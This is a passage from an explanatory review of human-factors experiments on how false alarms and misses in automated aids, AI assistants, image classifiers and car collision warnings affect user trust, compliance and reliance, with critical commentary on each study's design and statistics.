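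Students with the false-alarm-prone aid detected faults significantly worse than students with no aid, and took more than twice as long to respond. The miss-prone aid did not significantly worsen detection compared with having no aid, but it didn't improve it either. The two faulty aids also differed significantly in both detection and response speed.

Dixon and colleagues then looked at how often the students' answers agreed with the aid.

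| Student agreed with | Perfect aid | False-alarm-prone aid | Miss-prone aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| A correct alert | 96% | 93% | 100% |
| A correct silence | 93% | 92% | 82% |
| A false alarm | – | 35% | – |
| A miss | – | – | 5% |

Based on these shares, the average student with the false-alarm-prone aid overlooked about 3 of the 40 real faults and reported about 12 faults that hadn't happened. The average student with the miss-prone aid overlooked one or two and reported about 7 that hadn't happened.

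Students whose aid gave false alarms took four times as long to act on a true alert as those with the perfect aid, presumably because they checked the gauge first. Even after checking, they believed about a third of the false alerts. Dixon and colleagues reasonably count both the delay and the disagreement as signs of low compliance, but disagreeing with a false alarm is correct, and by that standard these students complied too much. The misses fooled hardly any students, because those who knew the aid's silence was unreliable watched the gauge themselves.

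### Why students watched a gauge they could have ignored

Misses had no measurable effect on compliance, as Meyer's analysis predicts. Students responded to the miss-prone aid's alerts as fast as those with the perfect aid did. False alarms affected both compliance and reliance. The effect on reliance showed up in the joystick task, where Dixon and colleagues measured tracking error only in the first few seconds of each trial, before any fault or alert. Students with the false-alarm-prone aid had no need to look at the gauge during that time, yet they tracked much worse than those with the perfect aid (p < 0.01). The result was the same when the analysis included only trials with no fault and no alert, so these students seem to have been looking at the gauge anyway.

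Dixon and colleagues offer three possible reasons. One is the number of interruptions, since the false-alarm-prone aid gave an alert on 72 of the 80 trials and the miss-prone aid on only 8. This explanation doesn't fit the data very well, because at least 18 seconds passed between an alert and the start of the next trial, so any distraction would have had to last a long time.

Another possible explanation is that false alarms are more noticeable than misses. A person who checks a false alarm sees the mistake at once, whereas a miss can go unnoticed. People might then come to see the aid as unreliable in general, both when it alerts and when it doesn't. But misses were also hard to overlook in this experiment. The students caught 95% of them, and the screen flashed after every trial.

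The third possibility is that students were preparing for the next alert. Alerts came on nine trials out of ten, nearly half of them were false, and judging one meant reading two new numbers and doing a sum, so it would make sense to do the sum early. Dixon and colleagues doubt this because students with this aid took longer to decide, when preparation should have made them quicker. But they might have been even slower without preparing. If students were preparing, their poor tracking is little evidence of how far they trusted the aid when it gave no alert, and the effect should shrink when alerts are rare. The data can't separate these explanations, and an aid that gave an alert on one trial in ten would be a better test.

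### Are false alarms worse than misses?

In this task, false alarms hurt detection and speed more than misses did. Tracking also looked worse with the false-alarm-prone aid (243 against 182 with the miss-prone aid), but the difference wasn't significant. Each group had only eight students, and the miss-prone group fell to seven after Dixon and colleagues dropped one whose tracking was exceptionally poor. Keeping that student would have narrowed the gap in tracking scores.

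The design also treats the two errors as equally serious, which they seldom are. Every student could make up for a miss by looking at the gauge, but a sleeping household can't do the same when a smoke detector misses a fire. The report, subtitled *Are false alarms worse than misses?*, supports an answer about how the two errors change people's attention and judgement when they can check for themselves. A designer can't use it to determine which error leads to more deaths.

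Faults also occurred on half of all trials, far more often than normal. If only 1% of 10,000 checks involved a fault, the false-alarm-prone aid would produce 7,920 false alarms and 100 true ones, and users would probably switch it off. The miss-prone aid would overlook 80 faults but raise no false alarms. When faults are rare, an aid that raises too many alarms therefore looks even worse to its user, while the user of a miss-prone aid may not discover its failures until something goes badly wrong.

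The clearest contrary evidence comes from Wickens and Colcombe's simulated cockpit, where pilots did better with the alert that had more false alarms. Their d′ for spotting conflicts was 3.38, against 1.89 with the alert that made equal numbers of each error, and their tracking error was about 11% lower. This may be partly because the alert was much better than the one in the gauge experiment, with about 70% of its warnings true. Pilots who responded late could also see more clearly where the other aircraft was heading, so hesitating could improve their answers. Wickens and Colcombe say they can't fully explain so large an improvement, and the comparison is between two separate experiments with 12 pilots each. They advise against extending the result to systems in which most alerts are false.

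### Are compliance and reliance separate?

Later experiments mostly agree that the two behaviours are related but differ on how. In a 2009 experiment by Stephen Rice, people searched aerial photographs for weapons with an aid that made either false alarms or misses. Both kinds of error reduced compliance and reliance, but false alarms had the larger effect on compliance and misses had the larger effect on reliance. Rice and McCarley later found the same lopsided pattern as in the gauge experiment, but it weakened when the aid didn't present its false alarms as explicit messages. This supports the idea that false alarms matter more because people notice them more.

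Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler tried to remove that difference. Sixty students looked for the digit 3 in blurred images. Before each image, they saw either a red label, meaning the aid expected a 3, or a green label, meaning it didn't. They also got feedback after every answer, so a false alarm was no more visible than a miss. The same pattern still appeared. When red labels were right 95% of the time, students also relied on the green ones. When red labels were right only 75% of the time, students gave the green ones no measurable weight, although green was right 90% of the time in both cases. The accuracy of the green labels made no significant difference to how students treated the red ones.

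One explanation is that people are more afraid of overlooking a problem than of raising a needless alarm, so any doubt about the aid makes them stop believing its all-clear. But with 15 students in each group, the experiment could easily have failed to detect a small effect of misses on compliance.

Trust may also play a different role in how people respond to the two errors. In the experiment behind *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm*, false alarms lowered compliance by lowering trust, as measured by questionnaire, while the evidence favoured the view that misses changed reliance in some other way. This seems plausible, because someone who knows that a monitor overlooks things can watch more closely without having a lower opinion of it.

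How obvious a mistake is may matter more than its type. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) cites a study by Madhavan and colleagues in which false alarms and misses on cases that people found easy had similar effects on trust. The stakes on trains also give reason to doubt that people will mind false alarms more than misses, since a false alarm may only cause a delay, while a miss may leave someone on the track.

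An aid can overlook the real fault while marking a healthy part, which is both a miss and a false alarm. In a fault-finding task that the same paper describes, this kind of mistake did more harm than a separate miss and a separate false alarm added together. Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*, studied something similar with 112 trained airport security screeners. The screeners examined realistic X-ray images of cabin bags, with software that marks possible explosives. According to a summary in *Science Security* (2025), the newsletter of their research institute, CASRA, screeners found fewer knives when a false alarm drew their attention to the wrong place.

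### Does distrust spread to other alarms?

Most people who work with alarms have several. In *Applying the Compliance-Reliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task* (Tunstall, Geels-Blair and Rice, 2013), participants monitored eight gauges, each with its own aid. Seven aids were perfect, and the eighth was right 70% of the time and made either false alarms or misses. When the eighth aid was faulty, participants complied less with the seven perfect aids and relied on them less. Both kinds of error had this effect, but the effect of false alarms was larger.

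*What Are the Predictors of System-Wide Trust Loss in Transportation Automation?* (2016) describes earlier experiments with two and four gauges that showed the same spread. Rice, Winter and colleagues then tested whether it also reaches unrelated devices. In an online survey, 94 Americans imagined a flight. Some read that the oxygen masks had dropped by mistake and that the pilot had told passengers the automation had failed and there was no emergency. They reported less trust in the masks, and also in the autopilot, flaps, landing gear and video screens. A second survey asked 120 people about a rental car whose low-fuel light came on when the tank was nearly full, and found the same result for the brakes, power steering, cruise control and reversing camera.

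Rice and colleagues also looked at who reacts this way. Age, income, education and experience with automation didn't predict it. The only predictor was how negatively people said they felt about failing automation, which explained about a fifth of the variation. That isn't surprising, because the question is so close to what it predicts.

The surveys are about imagined events, and people may be more suspicious on a questionnaire than when driving. The suspicion may also be reasonable, since a rental company that hasn't fixed the fuel light may not have checked the brakes either. In the gauge experiments, it is harder to justify distrusting all the aids because one was faulty, since people had the chance to learn that the other seven were never wrong. They may have found it too much trouble to track the reliability of each aid separately while doing the task.

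### Telling people how often the alarm is wrong

One simple remedy when people misjudge an alarm is to tell them its error rate. Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021) tested this in *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias* with 70 people, mostly students, who searched sonar images of the seabed for mines. Software drew a rectangle around anything it classified as a mine. It was right on 83% of images at both of its settings, but one setting wrongly marked 12% of the mine-free images and missed 22% of the mines, while the other wrongly marked 24% and missed 10%. Half of the participants learned before each block which setting was in use and how many false alarms to expect.

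The informed group trusted the software more (p = 0.04) and was equally ready to report a mine at both settings. The uninformed group reported mines more readily at the setting where the software did, although mines were just as common. This is the opposite of a cry-wolf effect, probably because nobody told the participants which alarms were false, and a novice can't tell from a grainy sonar picture. The students in the gauge experiment could check every alert and learned the answer within 30 seconds.

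The information didn't make anyone significantly better at finding mines. Once they had some practice, participants working alone were right 84% of the time, compared with 81% and 82% with the software, so better-calibrated trust could add little. The script's wording may not have helped either. It said that 12% or 24% *of the trials* would bring a false alarm, but those percentages applied only to images without a mine, which were half of the total, so the true figures were 6% and 12%. Knocton and colleagues suggest giving precision instead, the share of alarms that are correct, which a user needs to know to decide whether an alarm is worth answering. Precision was 87% and 79% at the two settings, which sounds much more reassuring than "24% false alarms".

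Feedback is another option. Wiczorek and Meyer gave 80 students a simulated quality check with an alarm that was either better or worse at the job than they were. Without feedback, students with the better alarm used it too little and were about as confident in their own judgement as in the alarm. Telling them after each decision whether they had been right increased their trust in the alarm, their use of it and their scores. Feedback didn't help the students with the worse alarm, who kept following it to some extent when they should have ignored it. Wiczorek and Meyer suspect that people think of the alarm as a teammate and feel they ought to share the decision with it, even when one of the two would do better alone.

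## An email assistant and an image classifier: which errors users forgive

Students in the gauge experiment did worse with false alarms than with misses, but they had to do a sum while steering a ball to check an alert. Checking is often much easier. In *Will You Accept an Imperfect AI?*, Kocielnik, Amershi and Bennett (2019) tested an email assistant. Its false alarms took little more than a glance to dismiss, and users preferred the version that gave more of them.

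### An assistant that looks for meeting requests

The assistant ran inside a copy of Microsoft Outlook's web inbox. It highlighted any sentence it took for a meeting request, and clicking the highlight opened a shortcut for adding the meeting to the calendar, with the date and time filled in. If it missed a request, the user had to spot it and enter the details by hand. The emails came from a public collection of messages from the energy company Enron.

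In a pretest, people expected an email assistant to be right about 75% of the time. Kocielnik and colleagues wanted theirs to fall short of that expectation, so they set its accuracy at 50%. They built two versions that made different errors on 20 emails.

| Version | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Correct silences | Precision | Share of requests caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False-alarm-prone | 5 | 2 | 8 | 5 | 38% | 71% |
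| Miss-prone | 5 | 8 | 2 | 5 | 71% | 38% |

They recruited 400 people through an online platform for paid tasks and dropped 75 who failed attention checks. Each of the remaining 325 used one version to deal with the 20 emails. The participants then rated how well it worked, as a percentage, and answered five questions about acceptance, such as whether they would use it and whether they found it annoying.

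People preferred the version prone to false alarms over the one prone to misses. Kocielnik and colleagues had predicted the reverse, since many designers believe that false alarms irritate users more than misses do.

| | False-alarm-prone | Miss-prone |
|---|---|---|
| Expected accuracy, before use | 76% | 75% |
| Perceived accuracy, after use | 71% | 58% |
| Acceptance before use (1–7) | 5.81 | 5.68 |
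| Acceptance after use (1–7) | 5.65 | 5.12 |

After use, the two groups' ratings differed by about 0.6 standard deviations for perceived accuracy and 0.4 for acceptance (p < 0.001 for both). Both groups overestimated the assistant, and those who had used the false-alarm-prone version did so by more.

### How much work each error leaves

Kocielnik and colleagues explain the preference by the effort of recovering from each error. A user who sees a wrong highlight can read the sentence and move on. A user whose assistant misses a request has to read more carefully and then schedule the meeting by hand. If dismissing a wrong highlight took three seconds and scheduling by hand took thirty, the errors would take 84 seconds to correct with the false-alarm-prone version and 246 with the miss-prone one. Both versions made the same number of errors, so the false-alarm-prone one leaves less work whenever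 a miss takes longer to fix than a false alarm.

This also helps explain why people put up with a precision of 38% here, when a webcam monitor with a precision of 48% greatly irritated some of Arakawa and Yakura's participants. The monitor's beep drowned out the lecturer, whereas a highlight doesn't interrupt anything. Precision alone is therefore a poor guide to how annoying a system will be.

The explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate it. Kocielnik and colleagues gave both versions five hits and five correct silences, so the false-alarm-prone group had 7 real requests in their inbox and the miss-prone group had 13. The miss-prone group had nearly twice as many meetings to schedule, and may have been dissatisfied partly because their task was longer. An inbox with ten requests and ten other emails would have avoided this. One version could have caught eight requests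 and raised eight false alarms, and the other could have caught two and raised two, and both would have been right half the time.

The question about accuracy may also have biased the result. Its scale ran from "Never correctly detects meetings" to "Always correctly detects meeting", which sounds more like a measure of the share of requests caught than of overall accuracy. The false-alarm-prone version caught 71% of requests, exactly the rating people gave it. The acceptance questions don't have this problem, so I would put more weight on the smaller difference in acceptance.

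Participants also had to handle every email, so they could hardly overlook a miss. In a real inbox, someone who relies on the highlights may skim the rest and learn about a missed request only when a colleague asks where they were. Misses would be harder to notice there, but more harmful.

Kocielnik and colleagues expect their result to hold for tools that leave the decision to the user and make wrong suggestions easy to ignore, such as autocorrect and suggested replies. They don't recommend false alarms in general. Users of a film recommender, for example, notice the bad films it suggests but not the good ones it leaves out. For cancer screening, the researchers say, the severity of each error's consequences matters more than the workload.

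### Preparing people for errors

The low accuracy served another purpose. According to a theory from marketing research, the expectation confirmation model, people's satisfaction with a product depends on the gap between what they expected and what they got. If so, lowering expectations beforehand should make an imperfect system more acceptable. Kocielnik and colleagues tried three ways of doing this:

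- an accuracy figure, with a half-filled dial and a statement that the assistant was right 50% of the time;
- examples, in a table of four sentences with the assistant's verdict on each, including a wrong verdict on "Can we discuss in the morning?";
- a slider, which ran from fewer detections (and more missed requests) to more detections (and more wrong suggestions).

A preliminary study with 150 people, 116 of whom passed the attention check, tested whether the slider, the examples and the accuracy figure worked as intended. The slider made people feel more in control, and the examples made them feel they understood the assistant better. The accuracy figure lowered expectations only a little. People who had read that the assistant was right half the time still expected it to be right 68% of the time, compared with 79% among those who hadn't seen the figure.

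In the main experiment, none of the three made a significant difference to people with the false-alarm-prone version. That fits the theory, because this version came close to what they had expected, so there was little disappointment to prevent. Among people with the miss-prone version, those who got one of the three rated their acceptance at 5.23 afterwards, compared with 4.56 for those who got none (p < 0.05).

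The slider helped most. Acceptance of the miss-prone version fell by 0.81 points during the task without any preparation and by 0.17 with the slider. It fell by 0.29 with the accuracy figure, which was not quite a significant improvement, and the examples had no significant effect. Each group had about 20 people, and the three methods didn't differ significantly from one another, so the ranking could easily change in a larger study.

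The slider seems to have changed nothing about the assistant, since each participant then worked with the version the researchers had assigned. If so, the benefit came from the feeling of control, or perhaps from the reminder that catching more requests means more wrong suggestions. A working slider might help more, because people who hate misses and people who hate false alarms could each choose their own threshold.

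Preparation changed how people felt about the assistant but didn't help them handle the emails faster or more accurately. The accuracy figure was 50% for both versions, even though their precision differed, with highlights right 71% of the time in one and 38% in the other.

### One false alarm among 14 images

The email assistant's errors were all harmless. Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025), in *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, looked at whether a false alarm damages trust more when it is serious and when it comes late. They analysed the answers of 364 people recruited online. Half imagined they were military operators looking for security risks, and half imagined they were social media moderators looking for images harmful to children.

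Each person saw 14 images, each with an AI system's verdict. Most people saw one false alarm, in which the system flagged something harmless as dangerous. It came on the first image, on the last or at a random point. A control group saw no error. A separate group of 117 people had already sorted the possible false alarms into severe and minor. After the last image, participants rated their trust in the system from 1 to 5.

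Trust averaged 3.03 among people assigned to severe errors and 3.27 among those assigned to minor ones (p = 0.04). Freel and colleagues call this effect small to moderate and report that severity explained 4% of the variation in trust, but their test statistic implies only about 1%. Timing mattered somewhat more (p < 0.001). Trust was highest when there was no error. It averaged 3.11 when the error came on the first image and 3.01 when it came on the last.

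Trust was lowest after a severe error on the last image, averaging 2.72, compared with 3.35 after a minor error on that image. In the military setting, a severe error at the end left trust between 0.74 and 0.91 points below five other groups, including both groups that saw no error. One participant wrote, "It 'only' made one mistake, but it was a really big one." In the social media setting, no two groups differed significantly.

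Freel and colleagues conclude that late, severe errors in high-stakes settings do the most damage to trust. Their evidence is reasonable for severity but thinner for timing and stakes. The most direct test of timing compares a severe error on the last image with a severe error on the first, and that comparison is not among their significant differences. When they left out the people who saw no error, the effect of timing was only just significant (p = 0.047), and the combined effect of timing and severity was not (p = 0.08).

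The setting made no significant difference in the overall analysis, either alone or in combination with the other factors. A severe late error lowered trust by 0.85 points in the military setting and 0.55 in the social media setting, compared with the matching group that saw no error. Only the first drop was significant, but that doesn't show the two drops differ. Each of the 16 groups had only about 23 people, and their averages were noisy. The two social media groups that saw no error differed from each other by 0.27 points.

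The design also limits how far the result applies to real alarms. People saw at most one error and rated their trust once, immediately after the last image, so an error on that image was freshest in their minds. The rating might look different a day later. They never had to decide whether to act on a warning, and the system's errors had no consequences for them. A single mistake in 14 images is also weak evidence of how trust holds up when most alarms are false.

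Other evidence on timing is mixed. Freel and colleagues cite one study in which people trusted a robot less if it failed at the end of a task, and another in which severe errors at the start did more harm. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020), in *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, showed 153 people 90 photographs in which software had supposedly marked the faces. Everyone saw the software make 18 errors, but most came early for some people and late for others. People noticed whether the software was getting better or worse, but their final trust didn't differ significantly between the two groups.

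### Does trust recover?

Some of Freel's participants forgave an early mistake. One who saw a false alarm on the first image went from thinking the system was bad to thinking it was surprisingly good. But a participant in the military setting wrote that a run of correct answers after a wrong first one meant nothing and that people should always check.

*A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023) used a betting game to study trust over time. A simulated AI system answered 60 made-up questions and stated how confident it was in each answer. The player decided whether the answer was right, bet up to ten cents on that decision and then learned the truth. The system's confidence was normally a fair guide, but for some players it answered questions 11 to 15 wrongly with high confidence. The other 55 questions were normal.

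Those five answers lowered the average bet from 7 cents to 5, and players also became worse at judging when the system was right (78% against 89%). In another experiment, Dhuliawala and colleagues varied the number of confidently wrong answers.

| Confidently wrong answers | Average bet up to question 40 | Average bet after question 40 | Earnings per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.6¢ | 6.8¢ | 5.3¢ |
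| 1 | 6.2¢ | 6.4¢ | 4.8¢ |
| 3 | 5.9¢ | 5.9¢ | 5.0¢ |
| 5 | 5.4¢ | 5.3¢ | 4.0¢ |
| 7 | 5.5¢ | 5.5¢ | 3.7¢ |
| 9 | 5.6¢ | 5.8¢ | 2.9¢ |

One wrong answer had no significant effect, but after three or more, players bet less for the rest of the game. This caution cost them money. A winning bet gained as much as a losing bet of the same size lost, so anyone who was right more than half the time would have earned most, on average, by always betting the full ten cents. Distrust also spread between subjects. When the confidently wrong answers were all about mathematics, players bet less on trivia too, and vice versa, although the drop was smaller than for the affected subject.

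The game took less than seven minutes on average, so the effect that Dhuliawala and colleagues call "long-term" was measured over only a few minutes. Players also couldn't know that the period of bad answers had ended. Some caution is sensible after five bad answers in 15, and 45 questions may be too few to show that it is no longer needed.

The players learned the correct answer after every question. Without that feedback, trust may hardly change. In an experiment by Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024), reported in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, 80 people judged whether images contained more blue or more orange squares. After they answered, an automated aid gave its own answer, and they could switch to it. Over 300 images, the aid improved from 50% to 100% correct for one group and worsened from 100% to 50% for the other.

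Trust ratings, collected every ten images, stayed flat in both groups and didn't differ between them. But people whose aid improved became slightly more willing to switch to its answer, and people whose aid got worse became slightly less willing. Neither trend was significant alone, but the difference between them was (p < 0.001). Holland and colleagues suspect that people had too little feedback to judge their own performance, which seems likely, since the images were split 51 to 49. They also describe an earlier, similar study in which trust fell in both groups, even the one whose aid was improving. A trust questionnaire can therefore miss changes in how people use a system, or even suggest the opposite change.

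The most recent evidence comes from a chatbot study, *CRiDiT* (Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi, September 2026). In it, 15 people used a chatbot for hiring, financial or legal tasks while a hidden researcher sometimes made its answers worse. After each answer, a program updated an estimate of the person's trust, based mostly on whether they had accepted the answer and partly on their ratings. In 16 of 25 cases, the estimate didn't change after the chatbot got worse. A standing warning that the system can make mistakes also had little effect. When it appeared alone to people who seemed to trust the chatbot too much, their estimated trust stayed the same 21 times out of 26.

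Ding and colleagues built this system to test their software, not to establish causes, and they based the formula for the trust estimate on their own judgement. When the estimate doesn't change, the person may have noticed the flaw and found it minor, or may never have noticed it. The second possibility would explain why correcting an answer lowered the trust estimate in three of nine cases, since a correction can reveal a mistake that the person had missed.

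Together with the betting game, this suggests that trust depends more on the errors people notice than on the errors a system makes. A false alarm that users can check at a glance is easier to notice than a subtly worse legal analysis.

### Are people harder on machines than on people?

A common claim is that people lose faith in a machine after a mistake they would forgive in a person. Researchers call this algorithm aversion. Some of Freel's participants made similar arguments. One wrote that the system's error could have killed people and that a human wouldn't have made it in that situation. Others objected that a machine can't be held responsible, and many wanted a person to make the final decision.

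These comments compare a machine that made a mistake with an imaginary person who didn't. A fair test has to show people the same mistake from both, but neither Freel and colleagues nor Kocielnik and colleagues included a person doing the same task as the machine.

There is also evidence against the claim, and it shows that people don't abandon machines at the first mistake. Freel and colleagues describe an experiment by Parasuraman and others in which people kept relying on an automated engine monitor after it had failed catastrophically in a simulation. The students in Wiczorek and Meyer's quality check kept following an alarm that was worse than their own judgement, and Ding's participants mostly carried on as before when the chatbot's answers got worse.

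Control may matter more to users than mistakes. Honeycutt and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, which found that people are more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they can correct its errors. The effect of Kocielnik's slider is consistent with this finding.

It can also be reasonable to judge machines more harshly than people. Someone who misreads an image once may have been tired, but software that misreads it will probably misread similar images too, as will every other copy of that software.

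### Guidelines for handling errors

Much of this thinking found its way into design advice. Amershi, Weld and colleagues (2019), in *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction*, boiled down more than 150 recommendations from companies and researchers to 18. Several deal with errors. Designers should:

- make clear how well the system works, including how often it may be wrong;
- make unwanted actions easy to dismiss or ignore;
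- make it easy to edit, refine or undo what the system got wrong;
- have the system do less when it is unsure, for instance by offering several suggestions instead of completing a word itself;
- let users find out why the system did what it did.

Amershi and colleagues had 49 design practitioners check the guidelines against 20 popular products. The study tested whether the guidelines were clear and relevant, but not whether following them helps users.

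There is only modest evidence that telling users how well a system works helps. In Kocielnik's study, stating the system's accuracy lowered expectations only part of the way and weakly increased acceptance of one version. In Knocton's, sonar operators trusted their software more when they knew its error rates, but they found no more mines.

Easy dismissal fits Kocielnik's explanation for why people tolerated so many wrong highlights, though the experiment never compared highlights with anything harder to dismiss. The drawback of this guideline for safety alarms is that people can also easily ignore a correct alert. Inattentive students in the aeronautics course, for example, failed to see the flashing border.

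Letting people correct a system's errors can lower their trust in it. In half of the conditions in Honeycutt's experiment, people could fix the software's errors by deleting wrong boxes and drawing missing ones around faces, and the researchers told them that the software would learn from this. In the other conditions, people only said whether each result was right. Those who made corrections trusted the software less and thought it less accurate, even when it appeared to improve in response (p < 0.01 for both).

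Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that fixing an error makes it more memorable, or that people resent the extra work. But they required a response to every image, while most products let users choose whether to correct errors. Lower trust isn't necessarily bad. If correcting errors makes people more aware of them, that may help a designer who wants users to stay alert, but may not help one who wants them to keep the system switched on.

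## Collision warnings in cars

Users of the email assistant could see which sentence had set off a wrong highlight, and drivers can sometimes see what set off a wrong warning. A car may beep at a van that edges out of a parking space and then stops, or it may beep on an empty road. Lees and Lee (2007), in *The influence of distraction and driving context on driver response*, tested whether these two mistakes affect drivers the same way.

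### Unnecessary and random alarms in a simulator

Sixty-four people aged 20 to 35 drove for about 27 minutes along a simulated city road at 35 mph, and all met the same 17 events. Twelve were harmless, such as an oversized vehicle that strayed into the driver's lane and moved back, or a car ahead that slowed gently to turn right. Four looked similar at first but then forced the driver to brake or swerve. In the last event, a parked car suddenly pulled out.

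Each driver had one of three warning systems or none, with 16 drivers in each group.

| System | When it sounded | Alarms | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | At the five real threats | 5 | 100% |
| Unnecessary alarms | At the five threats and the 12 harmless events | 17 | 29% |
| Random alarms | At the five threats and 12 other times, 100 metres before or after a harmless event | 17 | 29% |
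| None | Never | 0 | – |

A car at 35 mph takes more than six seconds to cover 100 metres, so drivers could see nothing that explained the random alarms. The two faulty systems are identical in signal detection theory, since each detected all five threats and gave 12 false alarms.

Half of the drivers in each group also did a distracting task. They scrolled through phrases on a touchscreen by the dashboard and picked one that matched a phrase they had memorised, earning ten cents for each correct answer.

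| | Accurate | Unnecessary alarms | Random alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the system (1–5) | 3.3 | 3.8 | 2.5 |
| Braked at a false alarm | – | 82% | 35% |
| Average drop in speed at a false alarm | – | 7.5 mph | 0.5 mph |

Drivers who got random alarms trusted their system significantly less than drivers who got unnecessary alarms or drivers whose system never gave a false alarm. The last two groups trusted their systems about equally.

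People slow down for a straying vehicle whether or not the car beeps, so the alarms don't explain the whole gap in braking. A fairer comparison is how the four groups behaved at the same 12 harmless events. Drivers with unnecessary alarms braked at these more often than any other group, so the alarms did cause some extra braking.

They also braked more often than the other groups at the four threats that developed gradually. Drivers with the accurate system and those with unnecessary alarms slowed down more than the rest. Drivers with random alarms behaved much like those with no system, braking less and swerving more. Lees and Lee think these drivers hesitated over the warning and then had too little time to brake.

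Drivers distracted by a screen took their foot off the accelerator sooner with any of the three systems than with none, even when the alarms were random. Among undistracted drivers, those with unnecessary alarms or no system reacted sooner than those with accurate or random alarms. Drivers with the accurate system may have reacted slowly because they had come to rely on its alarms and waited for one.

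None of the systems made a measurable difference when the parked car pulled out at the end. Collisions were rare and about equally common in all groups, so the experiment gives no direct evidence that any system prevents crashes. It had eight drivers for each combination of system and distraction, and Lees and Lee warn that a sample this small could detect only large effects.

Drivers may have been right to brake for the unnecessary alarms, because four of the 16 events that began in a similar way turned dangerous. A driver who saw a vehicle stray into the lane therefore had roughly a one-in-four chance of having to act, much higher than when an alarm sounded on a clear road. Drivers may also have learned from the unnecessary alarms which situations to watch. Lees and Lee couldn't tell whether these drivers got better at recognising danger or just became more willing to brake at everything.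 They also expect unnecessary alarms to become annoying over months of driving, which a 27-minute session can't test.

### Eight kinds of alarm

The experiment came out of a classification of alarms that Lees and Lee based on earlier work on trust. According to that work, people's trust in a machine depends on how well it performs, whether they can follow how it works, and what its designers meant it to do. Each factor becomes a yes-or-no question about an alarm, and the answers combine into eight types.

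| Type | Designers intended it? | Driver can see why it came? | Useful? | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | Yes | Yes | Yes | Builds trust |
| Unnecessary | Yes | Yes | No | Shows how the system works, but annoys if frequent |
| Incomprehensible | Yes | No | Yes | Driver may ignore it |
| Unappreciated | Yes | No | No | Lowers trust and compliance |
| Fortuitous | No | Yes | Yes | Helps, but may lead drivers to use the system in unplanned ways |
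| Nuisance | No | Yes | No | Shows how the system works, but hurts its credibility |
| Unforeseen | No | No | Yes | Same as for fortuitous alarms |
| False | No | No | No | Undermines trust |

A roadside object on a bend might cause a nuisance alarm, and sensor noise might cause a false alarm in this narrow sense. Signal detection theory classifies alarms only by whether the condition was present, so all four types that don't help the driver count as false alarms.

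The theory still describes the detector correctly, and the classification adds what a driver can learn from its mistakes. A driver who notices that her car beeps at parked vehicles on bends can discount those beeps and take the others seriously. If the false alarms are random, she can't tell which alarms to trust, so she has to discount them all. Lees and Lee conclude that designers should work harder to get rid of random alarms than unnecessary ones. They also warn that a more complex algorithm might give fewer false alarms but still lose drivers' trust if its remaining mistakes are harder to understand.

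Their experiment compared only accurate, unnecessary and false alarms, and didn't vary the designers' intent. The main finding has some support elsewhere, though. *Influences of Vehicle Communication on Human Driving Reactions* describes a simulator study of 80 drivers in city traffic. False warnings made drivers less willing to accept the system, but the drop was smaller when they could understand the reason for the warning.

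People can dislike an alarm even when they understand it. In Arakawa and Yakura's experiment, a student looking up a word was "disgusted" by a beep despite knowing exactly why it had sounded.

### A smart home that guesses wrong

The same idea applies to systems that act without asking. Chiang, Chou and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring the Design Space of User-System Communication for Smart-home Routine Assistants*, invited 20 people in Taiwan to a laboratory furnished as a living room. They imagined that a ceiling camera was learning their habits. Each participant acted out 12 short scenes, such as waking up and wanting the light on, while a researcher secretly switched appliances on for them. Sometimes the researcher chose the wrong appliance, or switched it on too early or too late.

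Participants accepted some wrong actions. One excused a mistake because the two remote controls lay side by side. Another wanted the air conditioner and got the television, but thought he might well have turned that on afterwards. "So it was predicting my next move," he said. People were less forgiving when a mistake took effort to undo, such as walking across the room to switch something off. They also disliked actions that came without notification, which frightened some of them.

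Some scenes included a message stating the system's confidence, such as "20% confidence" or "high confidence". Participants mostly forgave mistakes made with low confidence and resented those made with high confidence. This matches the betting game in the previous section, where a few confidently wrong answers made players cautious for the rest of the session. But some people put a correct action down to luck if the system had been only 20% sure.

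The study supports Lees and Lee only loosely, because Chiang and colleagues interviewed people about imagined situations and didn't compare reasonable mistakes with unreasonable ones in a controlled way. The participants also didn't live with the system for a month. Turning on the television when someone reaches for the air conditioner may seem like a reasonable mistake at first, but it probably wouldn't if it happened every time.

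### Beeps that drivers ignored

More recent experiments show drivers can stop using even a fairly good warning altogether. Song and Wolfe (2026), in *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, showed people dashcam clips lasting one to five seconds. In their first experiment, every clip contained a hazard, and 46 drivers pressed a key to show whether it was on the left or the right. Three quick beeps sounded 0.5 or 0.25 seconds before the hazard began, as it began, or 0.1 seconds after. The beeps were missing from a fifth of the clips that were meant to have them.

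The beeps made people faster at every timing, and the earliest ones saved about 0.4 seconds. Accuracy stayed above 90%, though it fell about three percentage points with the earliest beeps. People still used the beeps they heard even though others were missing, much as the gauge watchers trusted the alerts of an aid that often missed faults.

In the second experiment, with 48 new drivers, only half of the clips contained a hazard. The drivers had to decide whether there was a hazard and, if so, point out where it was. A beep sounded in half of the clips, when the hazard began or, if there was none, at a random time.

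| Group | Hazards with a beep | Hazards without a beep | Beeps without a hazard | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High reliability | 80 | 20 | 20 | 80% |
| Low reliability | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50% |

The beeps didn't make people in either group faster or more accurate at finding hazards. The data on speed were about 12 times more likely if the beeps made no difference than if they did, which is evidence against an effect on speed, not just a failure to detect one.

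The low-reliability group was right to ignore the beep, because half of the clips contained a hazard whether or not it sounded. More surprisingly, the other group gained nothing from a warning that was right four times in five. Drivers found more than 90% of hazards on their own, which left little room for better accuracy, but they could still have been faster.

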